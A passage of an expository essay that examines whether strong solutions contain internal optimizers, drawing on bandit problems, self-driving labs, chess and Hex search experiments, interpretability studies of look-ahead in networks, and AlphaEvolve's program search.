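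The formula is this simple only because the effects add up and the costs are quadratic. If the gates can open only so far, or if the damage jumps once the water reaches the top of the levee, the best policy is more complicated. The formula also applies only if the council knows what the gates do. Otherwise, the council has to find out by using them.

### When the best policy has to learn

The simplest problem of that kind is a bandit with two slot machines. The old machine pays £1 on 60% of pulls. Nobody has tried the new one, and every payout rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The player gets four pulls.

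On average, the new machine pays out half the time, so a player with one pull should choose the old machine. With four pulls, trying the new one might be worth it, since the player can keep using it if it is good. Consider the rule "start with the new machine, stay while it pays, and go back to the old one at the first failure." The chance that the new machine pays on each of the first j pulls is the average of pʲ over all payout rates p, which is 1/(j + 1). So:

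1. The expected winnings from the new machine are 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ £1.283.
2. The new machine first fails on pull 1 with probability 1/2, on pull 2 with probability 1/6 and on pull 3 with probability 1/12. This leaves 3, 2 or 1 pulls for the old machine, or 1.917 on average, which are worth 0.6 × 1.917 = £1.15.
3. The total is about £2.43, compared with £2.40 for always using the old machine.

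With three pulls, the same calculation gives £1.78 for the rule and £1.80 for the old machine, so the player should try the new machine only if at least four pulls are left. In the four-pull game, working backward from the last pull shows that no policy does better than the rule.

The best policy therefore starts with a pull that loses 10p on average, because of what the player might learn from it. This is step 3 on the scale. No policy that ignores the results can match it, but the gain is only a little over 1%. Even over a million pulls, learning can never improve on the old machine by more than 13%, because a player who already knew the new machine's rate would average 68p a pull.

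Learning of this kind can be very simple. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues note in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that the best policy for machines like these only needs a count of how often each one has paid and failed to pay. If both machines are new and there are 20 pulls, only 8,855 different records can come up before a pull, so the whole policy fits in a small table.

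They wanted to know whether training would produce a learner like this without anyone designing it. They trained neural networks with memory on many 20-step games. In four of the tasks, the network played two slot machines whose payout rates changed from game to game. In ten others, it had to predict the next observation. They chose tasks for which mathematicians can calculate the "Bayes-optimal" policy, meaning the best possible one given the odds of drawing each game.

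The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as the Bayes-optimal policy. Their weights didn't change during a game, so they learned only through their memory. To compare the inner workings, the team also looked for a translation between the networks' memory and the optimal policy's records. The optimal policy reproduced the networks' behavior well, but the networks didn't always reproduce the optimal policy's behavior. The team suspects that the networks remember more than they need to. For example, the optimal policy's records are the same whether a machine paid before or after it failed, but a network may store the two orders differently.

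This is good evidence that training can put a learner inside a model, at least on small tasks. The evidence about inner workings is weaker, because even untrained networks often had memories that translated fairly well into the ideal records. Mikulik and colleagues also warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may not reach it.

Training on a different objective can produce a different kind of learner. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler* (2026) studies transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on records of earlier pulls labeled with the best machine. A network that learned this perfectly would choose each machine with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. In the four-pull game, it would try the new machine first only 40% of the time, and on the last pull it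 would sometimes choose the machine it expected to pay less. It would still learn from results but earn less than the Bayes-optimal policy.

### Laboratories that choose their next experiment

In a "self-driving" laboratory, a program picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to pick the next. Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimization. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far, scores possible experiments by how promising and how uncertain their results are, and picks the one with the highest score. It learns from feedback and runs a search, but only over settings that the researchers have listed, such as temperatures and mixtures.

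*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how much reacting to results helps in materials science and chemistry. Its main measure is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a comparison method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the laboratory's program needs. The median was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. The lowest value was for choosing a single temperature, compared with human researchers, who also react to results. The highest was for making thin metal films with four adjustable settings, compared with random choices. The factor tended to be larger when there were more settings to adjust.

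The median doesn't measure the adaptivity gap, because most of the comparisons are with random experiments, and a good fixed plan might do better than those. Six of the 33 values in the review compare the program with evenly spread experiments chosen in advance, and these six range from 2.5 to 61. Evenly spread experiments aren't necessarily the best fixed plan either. Only about 40% of the 111 studies that the team found reported any comparison, so laboratories that gained little may be missing.

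The acceleration factor also counts experiments, while the adaptivity gap compares scores, and the two can be very different. Gongora and colleagues, whose study is in the review, searched for tough 3D structures with a program that needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid of 600 designs. Their gain in toughness over random choices was only a factor of about 1.2. In the studies that measured how much better the best material was, the ratio was between 1 and 2.

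Adesiji and colleagues ran simulations to see what determines these numbers. No method can beat random choice by more than the ratio of the best possible result to a typical one, so there is little to gain if most materials are nearly as good as the best. The gain is larger when good results are concentrated in a small region. In the published studies, the improvement peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments for each adjustable setting and then shrank, because random choices catch up once they have covered most of the possibilities.

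Prior knowledge can matter more than feedback. In another study from the review, Shields and colleagues compared a program with 50 expert chemists at improving the yield of a reaction. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, but the program had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

The most direct measurement of what feedback adds comes from biology. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer et al., 2026) collected 1,389 CRISPR screens, experiments that switch off genes one at a time to find "hits", the genes that affect a cell in some way. Because the results already existed, a screen could be replayed with any method of choosing genes. Each method chose ten batches of 100 genes, together about 5% of the total, and was scored by how many hits it found compared with random choice. The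 tests used 20 recent screens kept out of the training data.

Their tests included language models that chose genes with and without seeing the results of earlier batches:

| Method | Sees results? | Hits compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | No | 3.65 times |
| GLM-5.1 | Yes | 4.00 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 4.38 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 4.71 times |
| Two methods that learn each screen from scratch | Yes | 2.41 and 2.59 times |
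| AssayFormer, trained on earlier screens | Yes | 4.83 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro for three batches, then AssayFormer | Yes | 5.67 times |

Feedback improved the two language models by only 8% to 10%. Gemini without any results did far better than the two methods that reacted to every batch but had no information from earlier screens. For this task, then, a fixed plan based on good knowledge of biology beats a policy that reacts to results without that knowledge.

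The best system does use feedback, however. AssayFormer is a small neural network that Edwards and colleagues trained on 1,349 earlier screens. They rewarded it only for hits beyond those that a version without results would have found, and it did worse when they rewarded it for all hits. In one test screen, it found 11 hits in the fourth batch when it could see the earlier results and 7 when it couldn't. The combined system found 1.29 times as many hits as Gemini without results, which is a rough estimate of the adaptivity gap for the task. The estimate could be too high, because part of the gain comes from what AssayFormer learned from earlier screens and because a better fixed plan may exist, or too low, because a better system that reacts to results may exist.

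*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) found no gain from feedback when language models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, planned experiments from a record of earlier results. The models did about as well when the researchers shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the experiments. The newer models in the 2026 study do use results, though Edwards and colleagues say that they still rely mostly on what they knew before the first experiment. So we can't assume that a system reacts to results just because it receives them.

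### A test for open-ended tasks

None of these numbers applies directly to an open-ended project such as curing a disease. The theorems assume that the designer has a complete list of items or tests, and most also assume that the designer knows the odds for each. In an open-ended project, a result can add something to the list. A failed experiment might suggest a compound that nobody had thought of, and a landslide might give the flood authority a cheap site for a dam. Feedback is probably worth more in these projects than in the theorems, because a plan fixed in advance can't include an option that nobody knows about yet, but this is a guess.

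Researchers could measure it by extending the design of the CRISPR study. They would give the same planner the same budget for the same task under several conditions:

- It sees no results.
- It sees results at one or two scheduled reviews.
- It sees every result as it comes in.
- It writes a list of simple rules in advance, like the thresholds for skipping tasks, and someone else follows them.

Comparing the first condition with the third would measure the value of reacting. Comparing the fourth with the third would measure how much of that value needs a planner at run time. If the rules performed nearly as well as the planner, people could use the solution without running an AI system alongside it.

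The obstacle is that each comparison needs many runs. Edwards and colleagues could replay old screens because somebody had already tested nearly every gene in them, but nobody has a record of what would have happened under every other way of running a cancer institute. Large software projects and simulated companies would be easier to start with, because researchers can reset and rerun them.

The condition with one or two reviews is the most relevant to the disagreement between Soares and Drexler. If Soares is right that surprises come faster than any schedule of reviews can handle, the score should keep rising as the planner sees results more often, especially on long projects. If Drexler is right that surprises seldom require a new strategy faster than people can choose one, a few reviews should achieve most of the gain, and people could respond to the results themselves.

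## Whether training can replace search at run time

A solution often has to respond to events while it is in use. It can search for a new answer each time, as the program that compares gate schedules does every morning, or it can apply a rule worked out in advance, like the formula that corrects 62% of the error in the reservoir level. Few problems have a formula that simple, but engineers can often get a fast rule by training a neural network on many solved cases. If such rules could match search on hard problems, the best solutions would have less need for an optimizer at run time.

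### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the two approaches direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer computes a solution for each case as it comes up. An amortized optimizer uses a collection of cases with good solutions to fit a function that maps a case directly to a solution. Preparing the solutions takes a lot of work, but each later use takes little, and the initial work is spread over all the later uses.

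Suppose the gate program takes ten minutes to compare its schedules. The council could run it on 100,000 past and invented weather forecasts, which would take one computer about two years, and then train a network on the results. The trained network could output a schedule in a fraction of a second.

With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one only gets better at predicting solutions like those it learned from. Millidge's example is asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. A perfect predictor of today's internet would write what people today might write under that title, because the data contains no real textbook from 2100. Similarly, the council's network would have few relevant examples to draw on in a flood larger than any in its training cases, while the search would still work as long as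 its model of the river stayed accurate.

Millidge thinks amortized systems are probably safer, because a direct optimizer given more computing power can act in ways quite unlike anything it did before, whereas an amortized one tends to stay close to its past behavior. Direct optimization also works poorly with chance events, hidden information and very large numbers of possible actions, and open-ended problems tend to have all of these. He expects advanced AI to be mostly amortized with some direct optimization added, though he is very uncertain about this.

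The strongest game-playing programs combine training with search. A trained network suggests promising moves and judges positions, so the search can skip most bad moves and stop long before the end of the game. People seem to do something similar, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues. In one standard experiment, each of two buttons usually leads to its own set of options but occasionally leads to the other button's set, and choosing the right option wins money. When a win follows one of these unusual transitions, a person acting on habit presses the same button again, but a person who plans ahead presses the other one because it is more likely to lead back to the winning options. Participants do a mixture of both.

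Other researchers have since argued that sophisticated habits can look like planning in this experiment, and that planning from wrong assumptions can look like habit. So behavior alone may not show which one a system is using.

### Board games with and without search

For every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, programmers have worked out the best possible result by starting from the checkmates and working backward. A program with these "endgame tables" looks up the position and plays a move that secures that result. This is at step 1 on the scale, and no search can improve on it. But adding the seventh piece made the tables more than 100 times larger, from about 150 gigabytes to about 18 terabytes, and a game starts with 32 pieces.

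Outside the tables, a network has to generalize from the positions it has seen. Researchers measure playing strength with Elo ratings, in which a player rated D points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points, or about 91% with a 400-point lead. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported a rating of 5,185 for their Go program AlphaGo Zero when it used tree search, which looks ahead through many possible continuations. When it played the network's preferred move without search, its rating was 3,055. If the formula holds for gaps this large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

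Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess by imitating an engine that searches. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced about 15 billion examples and took 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

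The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data. Against people on Lichess, it reached a blitz (fast game) rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign lost games that a program would keep playing, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

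The player still does a narrow form of search, looking one move ahead. It runs the network once for every legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest estimate. It also gets some help from Stockfish. When the network rated all of its top five moves as more than 99% likely to win, the player tended to switch between different ways of winning without finishing the game. In such cases, if Stockfish also evaluates the position as won, the player uses Stockfish's choice among the five.

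Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that shows how much different amounts of search help. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the same method.

| System | Plays the network's first choice | Judges the position after each legal move | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
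| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | not tested | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | not tested | not tested | 2935 |

Comparing moves one step ahead helped both AlphaZero and Leela, and searching deeper helped them more. The systems differ in training and in the information they have about earlier moves, so small gaps between rows mean little. But Leela's network alone is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's. That is about three-quarters of the 693 points that search added to AlphaZero, so better training can replace much of an older program's search. Search still added 566 points to Leela, which means the full engine would score about 96% against its network alone.

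Larger networks closed some of the gap with Stockfish. The transformer's rating rose from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. The last doubling added only 40 points, and the network was still 636 points behind Stockfish, which had 1.5 seconds per position. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap. A network that copies Stockfish is also unlikely to become much better than the version it copies.

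The leading chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, on a scale that isn't comparable with Lichess's. But more search does not always make up for poor judgment. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its position at a level that usually means a more than 99% chance of winning, but the game was a draw. Leela was searching too, but its network had learned to recognize a kind of position that Stockfish's much larger search misjudged.

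### An exchange rate between training and run time

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions from different stages of training. On the 9×9 board, he then varied the number of positions each version's tree search examined during play, from 1 to 512.

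Jones found that ten times as much computing in training could replace about 15 times as much at run time without loss of strength, down to a search of a single position. At this rate, replacing a 512-position search takes about 200 times as much training, because log 512/log 15 ≈ 2.3 and 10^2.3 ≈ 200. He was surprised that one could replace the other so easily, since he had expected computing at run time to be much "cheaper". He gave the same explanation that Hubinger and colleagues had given for expecting search, that training has to prepare for every case while a search has to handle only one.

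Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often people will use the network. Suppose the same rate applies to the gate program. The council can train a network for 1,000 hours and let it compute for 15 seconds per decision, or train it for 10,000 hours and let it compute for one second. The longer training takes an extra 9,000 hours, or 32.4 million seconds, and saves 14 seconds per decision, so it saves time overall only after about 2.3 million decisions. A busy chess website could make that many decisions quickly, but a council that sets its gates once a morning would need more than 6,000 years.

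A project such as curing a particular disease happens only once, so this calculation favors computing at run time. Training can still be the better choice if the network is also useful for many other problems, as large language models are, because the compute used for training is then spread across all of them.

The computing needed for training also grows with the size of the problem. In Jones's experiments, the amount needed to train a perfect player rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that trend continued, going from 9×9 to 13×13 would take about 2,400 times as much. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found a similar relationship between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones measured how much training replaces a given amount of search only in Hex on a 9×9 board, where perfect play is within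 reach. Nobody knows whether the same ratio holds for tasks without fixed rules.

### Longer thinking in language models

A language model can do more computation on a question by writing out its reasoning before answering. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested how much this helps by adding the word "Wait" whenever their model, s1, was about to stop reasoning. On a 30-problem mathematics competition for high-school students, its score rose from 15 to 17. The model's training stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from the extra computation at run time, although two problems is a small difference.

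The gain from reasoning at run time depends heavily on the task. In 2024, Zayne Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers and found that writing out the reasoning before answering raised scores by about 12 percentage points in mathematics and 14 in symbolic puzzles. On tasks without mathematics, symbolic puzzles or formal logic, such as general knowledge questions, it added less than one point on average. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added.

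This suggests that extra thinking helps when an answer depends on a chain of steps too long for a single pass through the network, and does little when the model only has to recall a fact. Chess involves long chains of steps, but thinking hasn't made up for a lack of specialized training there. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that no known language model plays at competition level by reasoning in words. The best in 2025 was OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition tournament between AI models. The much smaller transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates plays at grandmaster level without writing out any reasoning.

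These results concern short questions and games. None of them shows how much run-time thinking matters in a project that lasts for weeks.

### Looking for search inside networks

A trained network might run a search of its own, in which case replacing an explicit search with the network would only move the optimizer inside it, where it is harder to see. Apart from the computation required, the usual reason to doubt that networks do this is the structure of transformers. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that information passes through a transformer's layers once, in order, so a single pass has a fixed number of steps. The layers also don't share weights, so if a search had to judge positions at five different stages, training would have to teach the network to do so five separate times. Millidge agrees that this makes a powerful search inside a single pass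 difficult, but he thinks one could form across many passes if a model can write notes for itself to read later.

NicholasKees and janus also warn that a search might not look like a list of complete plans. A chess player often starts by looking for threats, since any good plan has to deal with them. A test that looks only for complete plans could miss this kind of search. A test can also find something that isn't there. If a simple program can predict "king safety" from a network's activity, the network may instead be tracking the number of pieces on the board, which often correlates with king safety. Researchers therefore try changing the network's internal activity to see whether its choice changes.

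In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network looks ahead when it runs without tree search. They used 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for the square h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

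They tested this in three ways:

- They made a slightly altered copy of each position and transferred the network's activity for one square from the copy to the original. In one of the later layers, transferring the activity for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) was enough, on average, to cut a 50% preference for the right move to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would cut it only to about 37%.
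- They found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Blocking this single connection, one of about 1.5 million, had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles.
- They trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random settings.

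This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. They also chose difficult puzzles, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and found a weak but better-than-chance signal. He also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. This suggests that the network holds information about more than one line at once, but it doesn't show that the network has a step that scores the lines and picks the better one.

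A newer Leela network seems to process its leading candidate moves largely separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into small, mostly interpretable features and found the 100 that most supported each of its two top-ranked moves. On average, the two sets shared only about 7% of their combined features. The last step turns each move's total support into a probability. An image classifier also ends by picking the best-supported label, and NicholasKees and janus don't think most people would call that a search.

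In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, the network could have checkmated immediately with its queen. It gave that move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing a pawn on the other side of the board raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%. Even a search one move ahead would have found the checkmate.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this kind of failure is common in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have played the right move at an earlier layer but ended up choosing another. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on these puzzles as on the ones the network solved. But its last layers increasingly favored safe moves, while most of the solutions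 involved sacrificing a piece. When they pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The same network can evaluate positions, and in 97% of these puzzles it rated the position after the right move as more likely to win than the position after the move it chose. So a program that used the network to compare just those two moves would nearly always have picked the right one. Leela's internal look-ahead influences its choice of move but does not determine it the way a tree search would.

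Evidence of something closer to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get stuck. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no planning program. They could read from its internal activity which way it would push each box, and changing that activity changed its moves. Its plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. During training, it began to form these plans as it began to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute. Unlike a transformer, this network can use the same layers repeatedly, which fits the argument about structure because reusing layers makes it easier to run a search.

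Language models can also prepare for something they will write later. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The model had two candidate endings and built a line toward one of them, but it planned fewer than ten words ahead, and the experiment didn't show how it chose between them.

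On other tasks, models use no such method. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several language models do arithmetic and found that many neurons each followed a narrow rule, such as responding when a number fell within a certain range, and together produced the right answer. The models used neither a general method like column addition nor a memorized table of answers. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude, where one pathway estimated the size of a sum while another worked out its last digit.

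Training without an explicit search can produce look-ahead, and in the Sokoban network it may have produced a real search. It can also produce large collections of narrow rules. Leela's network seems to have both look-ahead and narrow rules. A strong solution built from a trained network may therefore be partly at step 1 and partly at step 2, and its score will not show the proportion.

### What a world model leaves open

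Richens and colleagues proved that a system competent at many multi-step goals must encode how its environment works. They also showed that this doesn't hold for a system whose goals concern only the immediate result of each action.

The chess transformer has only one goal, so it could in principle play well without a complete model of the game. The answers of a gate network trained on 100,000 solved cases might imply a good model of the river, even if the network never uses that model to compare two schedules.

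But an engineer could reconstruct the model from the system's choices and then run a search on it. If the search did much better than the original system, that would be evidence that the system wasn't making full use of the information in the model.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test would repeat Jones's experiment on tasks closer to the ones people worry about, such as software projects of different lengths. Researchers would train models with different amounts of computing, vary how long each could think, and measure how much extra training replaces a given amount of thinking. If the extra training needed stays about the same as projects get longer, training can eventually replace thinking at run time. If it rises steeply, as the computing needed for perfect play does when a Hex board grows, the strongest solutions to long projects will keep computing at run time.

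Researchers could also test how each kind of system handles something new by changing a rule of chess, such as letting pawns move backward. They would tell both a chess engine that searches and a chess network about the change, without retraining either. The engine would judge positions less well, but its look-ahead would follow the new rule immediately. If the network lost far more strength than the engine, most of its skill would consist of stored answers, and it would be a poor substitute for search in open-ended problems, where nobody can foresee every situation.

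A third test would check whether the network contains the general-purpose search that Wentworth expects. Researchers would find the part of the network that represents its target and substitute a target it never pursued in training. In a Sokoban network, that might be a square that was never marked as a goal. If the network then planned a good route to the square, training would have produced a search that works for other goals too. If it kept pushing boxes toward the old targets or moved at random, its planning would be specific to the task it learned.

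## What automated program search returns

Finding out whether a trained network searches takes careful experiments, while checking a computer program is easier because people can read its code. So another way to test the claim that the best solutions contain optimizers is to have a computer try thousands of programs, keep the ones that score best, and examine what they do.

### How AlphaEvolve works

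Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and improves them by trial and error. It works only on problems where a computer can score each candidate (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). One example is fitting 26 circles into a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A computer can easily check an arrangement, though good ones are hard to find.

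The system works as follows:

1. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores the result.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt for a language model, along with the user's advice.
3. The model writes a changed version. DeepMind uses a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas.
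4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. If the program works and scores well, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database and starts again from step 2.

The database also preserves variety, because copies of one early success could otherwise fill it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes maintaining this variety by keeping several separate populations and by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexity.

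AlphaEvolve searches by generating candidate programs, scoring them and returning the best, but the programs it returns do not necessarily search.

### Programs that search

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several.

At first, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that output a mathematical object directly. Each slow call to the language model then produced only one object to score, so the researchers switched to search mode, in which every program AlphaEvolve writes is itself a search. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object that any earlier program found, and its score is the score of the best object it finds.

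Suppose a project can make 1,000 calls. It compares 1,000 objects if each call produces one object, but a billion if each call produces a program that checks 10,000 objects a second for 100 seconds. Picking the best of 1,000 random candidates takes about 10 bits of optimization, and picking the best of a billion takes about 30.

One search-mode problem concerns the sum of two random numbers, drawn independently from the same probability distribution between −1/4 and 1/4. The goal is to choose the distribution that spreads the sum most evenly, meaning that the peak of the sum's probability density is as low as possible. If all numbers in the range are equally likely, the peak is 2. Mathematicians have proved that no distribution can bring it below 1.28.

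They also had a formula that gives a peak of π/2 ≈ 1.571, which at one point they conjectured to be the best possible. Computers did better by cutting the range into equal pieces and adjusting the probability of each, and the record stood at 1.50992. After Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve about a method that earlier researchers had used for these adjustments, it wrote search programs that lowered the peak to 1.5032. The mathematician Damek Davis later tried several other optimization methods and couldn't improve on this. The best solutions are very irregular, which may be why they are hard to find.

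Whether this solution contains an optimizer depends on what people want. A mathematician who wants the lowest peak needs only the list of probabilities, which is a fixed object (step 0 on the scale), and can delete the search program that found it. If people want a program that will produce good answers to new problems, the search is part of the solution (step 2).

### Programs that work for every size

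In the other mode, which Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves a problem at every size. The evaluator runs the program on many sizes and averages the scores.

They used this mode for Kakeya sets. Take a prime number p and all the points (x, y, z) whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where counting wraps around after p − 1 like the hours on a clock. A Kakeya set contains a whole line of these points in every possible direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that, for any prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, builds a Kakeya set with at most

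p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points, which is enough to include a line in each of the 31 directions. For p = 101, it is 266,501 of about 1.03 million.

The program decides which points belong to the set by a fixed rule, based on which numbers are squares in this kind of arithmetic. It contains no search, so it is at step 1. The improvement on earlier work was small, because the best known construction already had the same first two terms. But because the rule is a formula, it also works for primes nobody has tested, and another AI system, Deep Think, could prove that it was right.

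AlphaEvolve was run in both modes on a problem about thin triangles. The task is to slide n triangles of height 1, each leaning at a slightly different angle, along a line so that they overlap and cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within 5 to 10 rounds, which took an hour or two. The arrangements it found were irregular.

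Georgiev and colleagues then asked for a short, readable program that would work for any n. AlphaEvolve's first attempts did worse than Keich's construction, especially for large n, and hints to try something different didn't fix this. When they suggested Keich's construction as a starting point, AlphaEvolve produced variations that, unlike the original, don't require n to be a power of 2. So for particular values of n, searching gave a better result than any general program AlphaEvolve found without help.

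### Who chose the search?

Georgiev and his colleagues chose search mode themselves. Their study shows that search programs score well on problems of this kind, but not that AlphaEvolve would have written them without being asked. When they wanted a general program for the triangles, they told AlphaEvolve to "avoid black-box optimization", so that program doesn't show that AlphaEvolve would have avoided optimizers without the instruction.

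They report that search mode gave much better results than asking for an object directly. This is useful evidence, but they didn't run a controlled comparison. They asked for the object directly on the first problem they ever tried, and they say their inexperience partly explains the poor results there.

Other researchers also choose the form of the program in advance. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, asked AlphaEvolve for procedures that repair a faulty object in small steps, rather than for the object itself. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, comes with a prompt for the circle problem that describes the "optimization routine" as "critically important" and suggests a library of optimization methods. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve three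 times with this prompt, and it found the best known arrangement every time. With a prompt that had few hints, it found that arrangement in one of three runs.

The choice of problems also affects what the search returns. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the system especially for NP-hard optimization problems, where programmers would already expect to need a search.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an unprompted test. Its system searched for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, under the rule that the nine cells where any three rows and three columns meet can't all be ones. For a grid with 11 rows and 21 columns, it found an arrangement with 116 ones, which an earlier proof shows is the maximum.

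Their starting program did no searching and simply output a grid with few ones. Even so, some of the programs that the language models wrote relied so heavily on random search that the team began to discourage this. They published seven of the resulting programs, all of which match a known maximum:

- Two do little more than print a grid stored in the code.
- Two use grids with a repeating pattern, in which shifting one row gives the next.
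- Three start from a stored grid, remove some ones at random, and then put ones back wherever the rules allow, repeating this to improve the grid.

So search appears even when it isn't requested, but other approaches also win. Seven programs are a small sample, and the instructions discouraged random search. The language models were also trained on code written by people, who often use search for problems like this.

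### Winners that don't search

In other projects, the winning programs compute an answer directly. Physicists use "scattering amplitudes" to work out how likely each outcome of a particle collision is, and their simulations calculate these amplitudes a huge number of times. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, Gu and Krippendorf (2026) had AI coding agents rewrite programs that calculate them. The evaluator scored a new program only if it agreed with a trusted one, usually to within one part in a million. The score measured speed in one experiment and the amount of arithmetic in another.

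The speed experiment started with a method that breaks each calculation into smaller ones of the same kind. It ended with a specialized method that reused intermediate results and was 805 times as fast on average. The arithmetic experiment covered 20 types of collision and cut the number of operations by a factor of about 48. These programs have nothing to search for, because each input has one right answer and a known way to calculate it. Comparing several candidate answers would only make them slower.

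In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity while the model processes a request. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design that calculates a weighted average over the words of the request. Each design's score depended on how many harmless requests it flagged and how many attacks it missed. One of the designs AlphaEvolve found beat the other probes. Researchers train a probe beforehand, and at run time it turns the model's activity into a single number without searching. The evolved designs cost almost the same to run as the hand-designed ones, which are over 10,000 times cheaper than asking a language model to judge each request.

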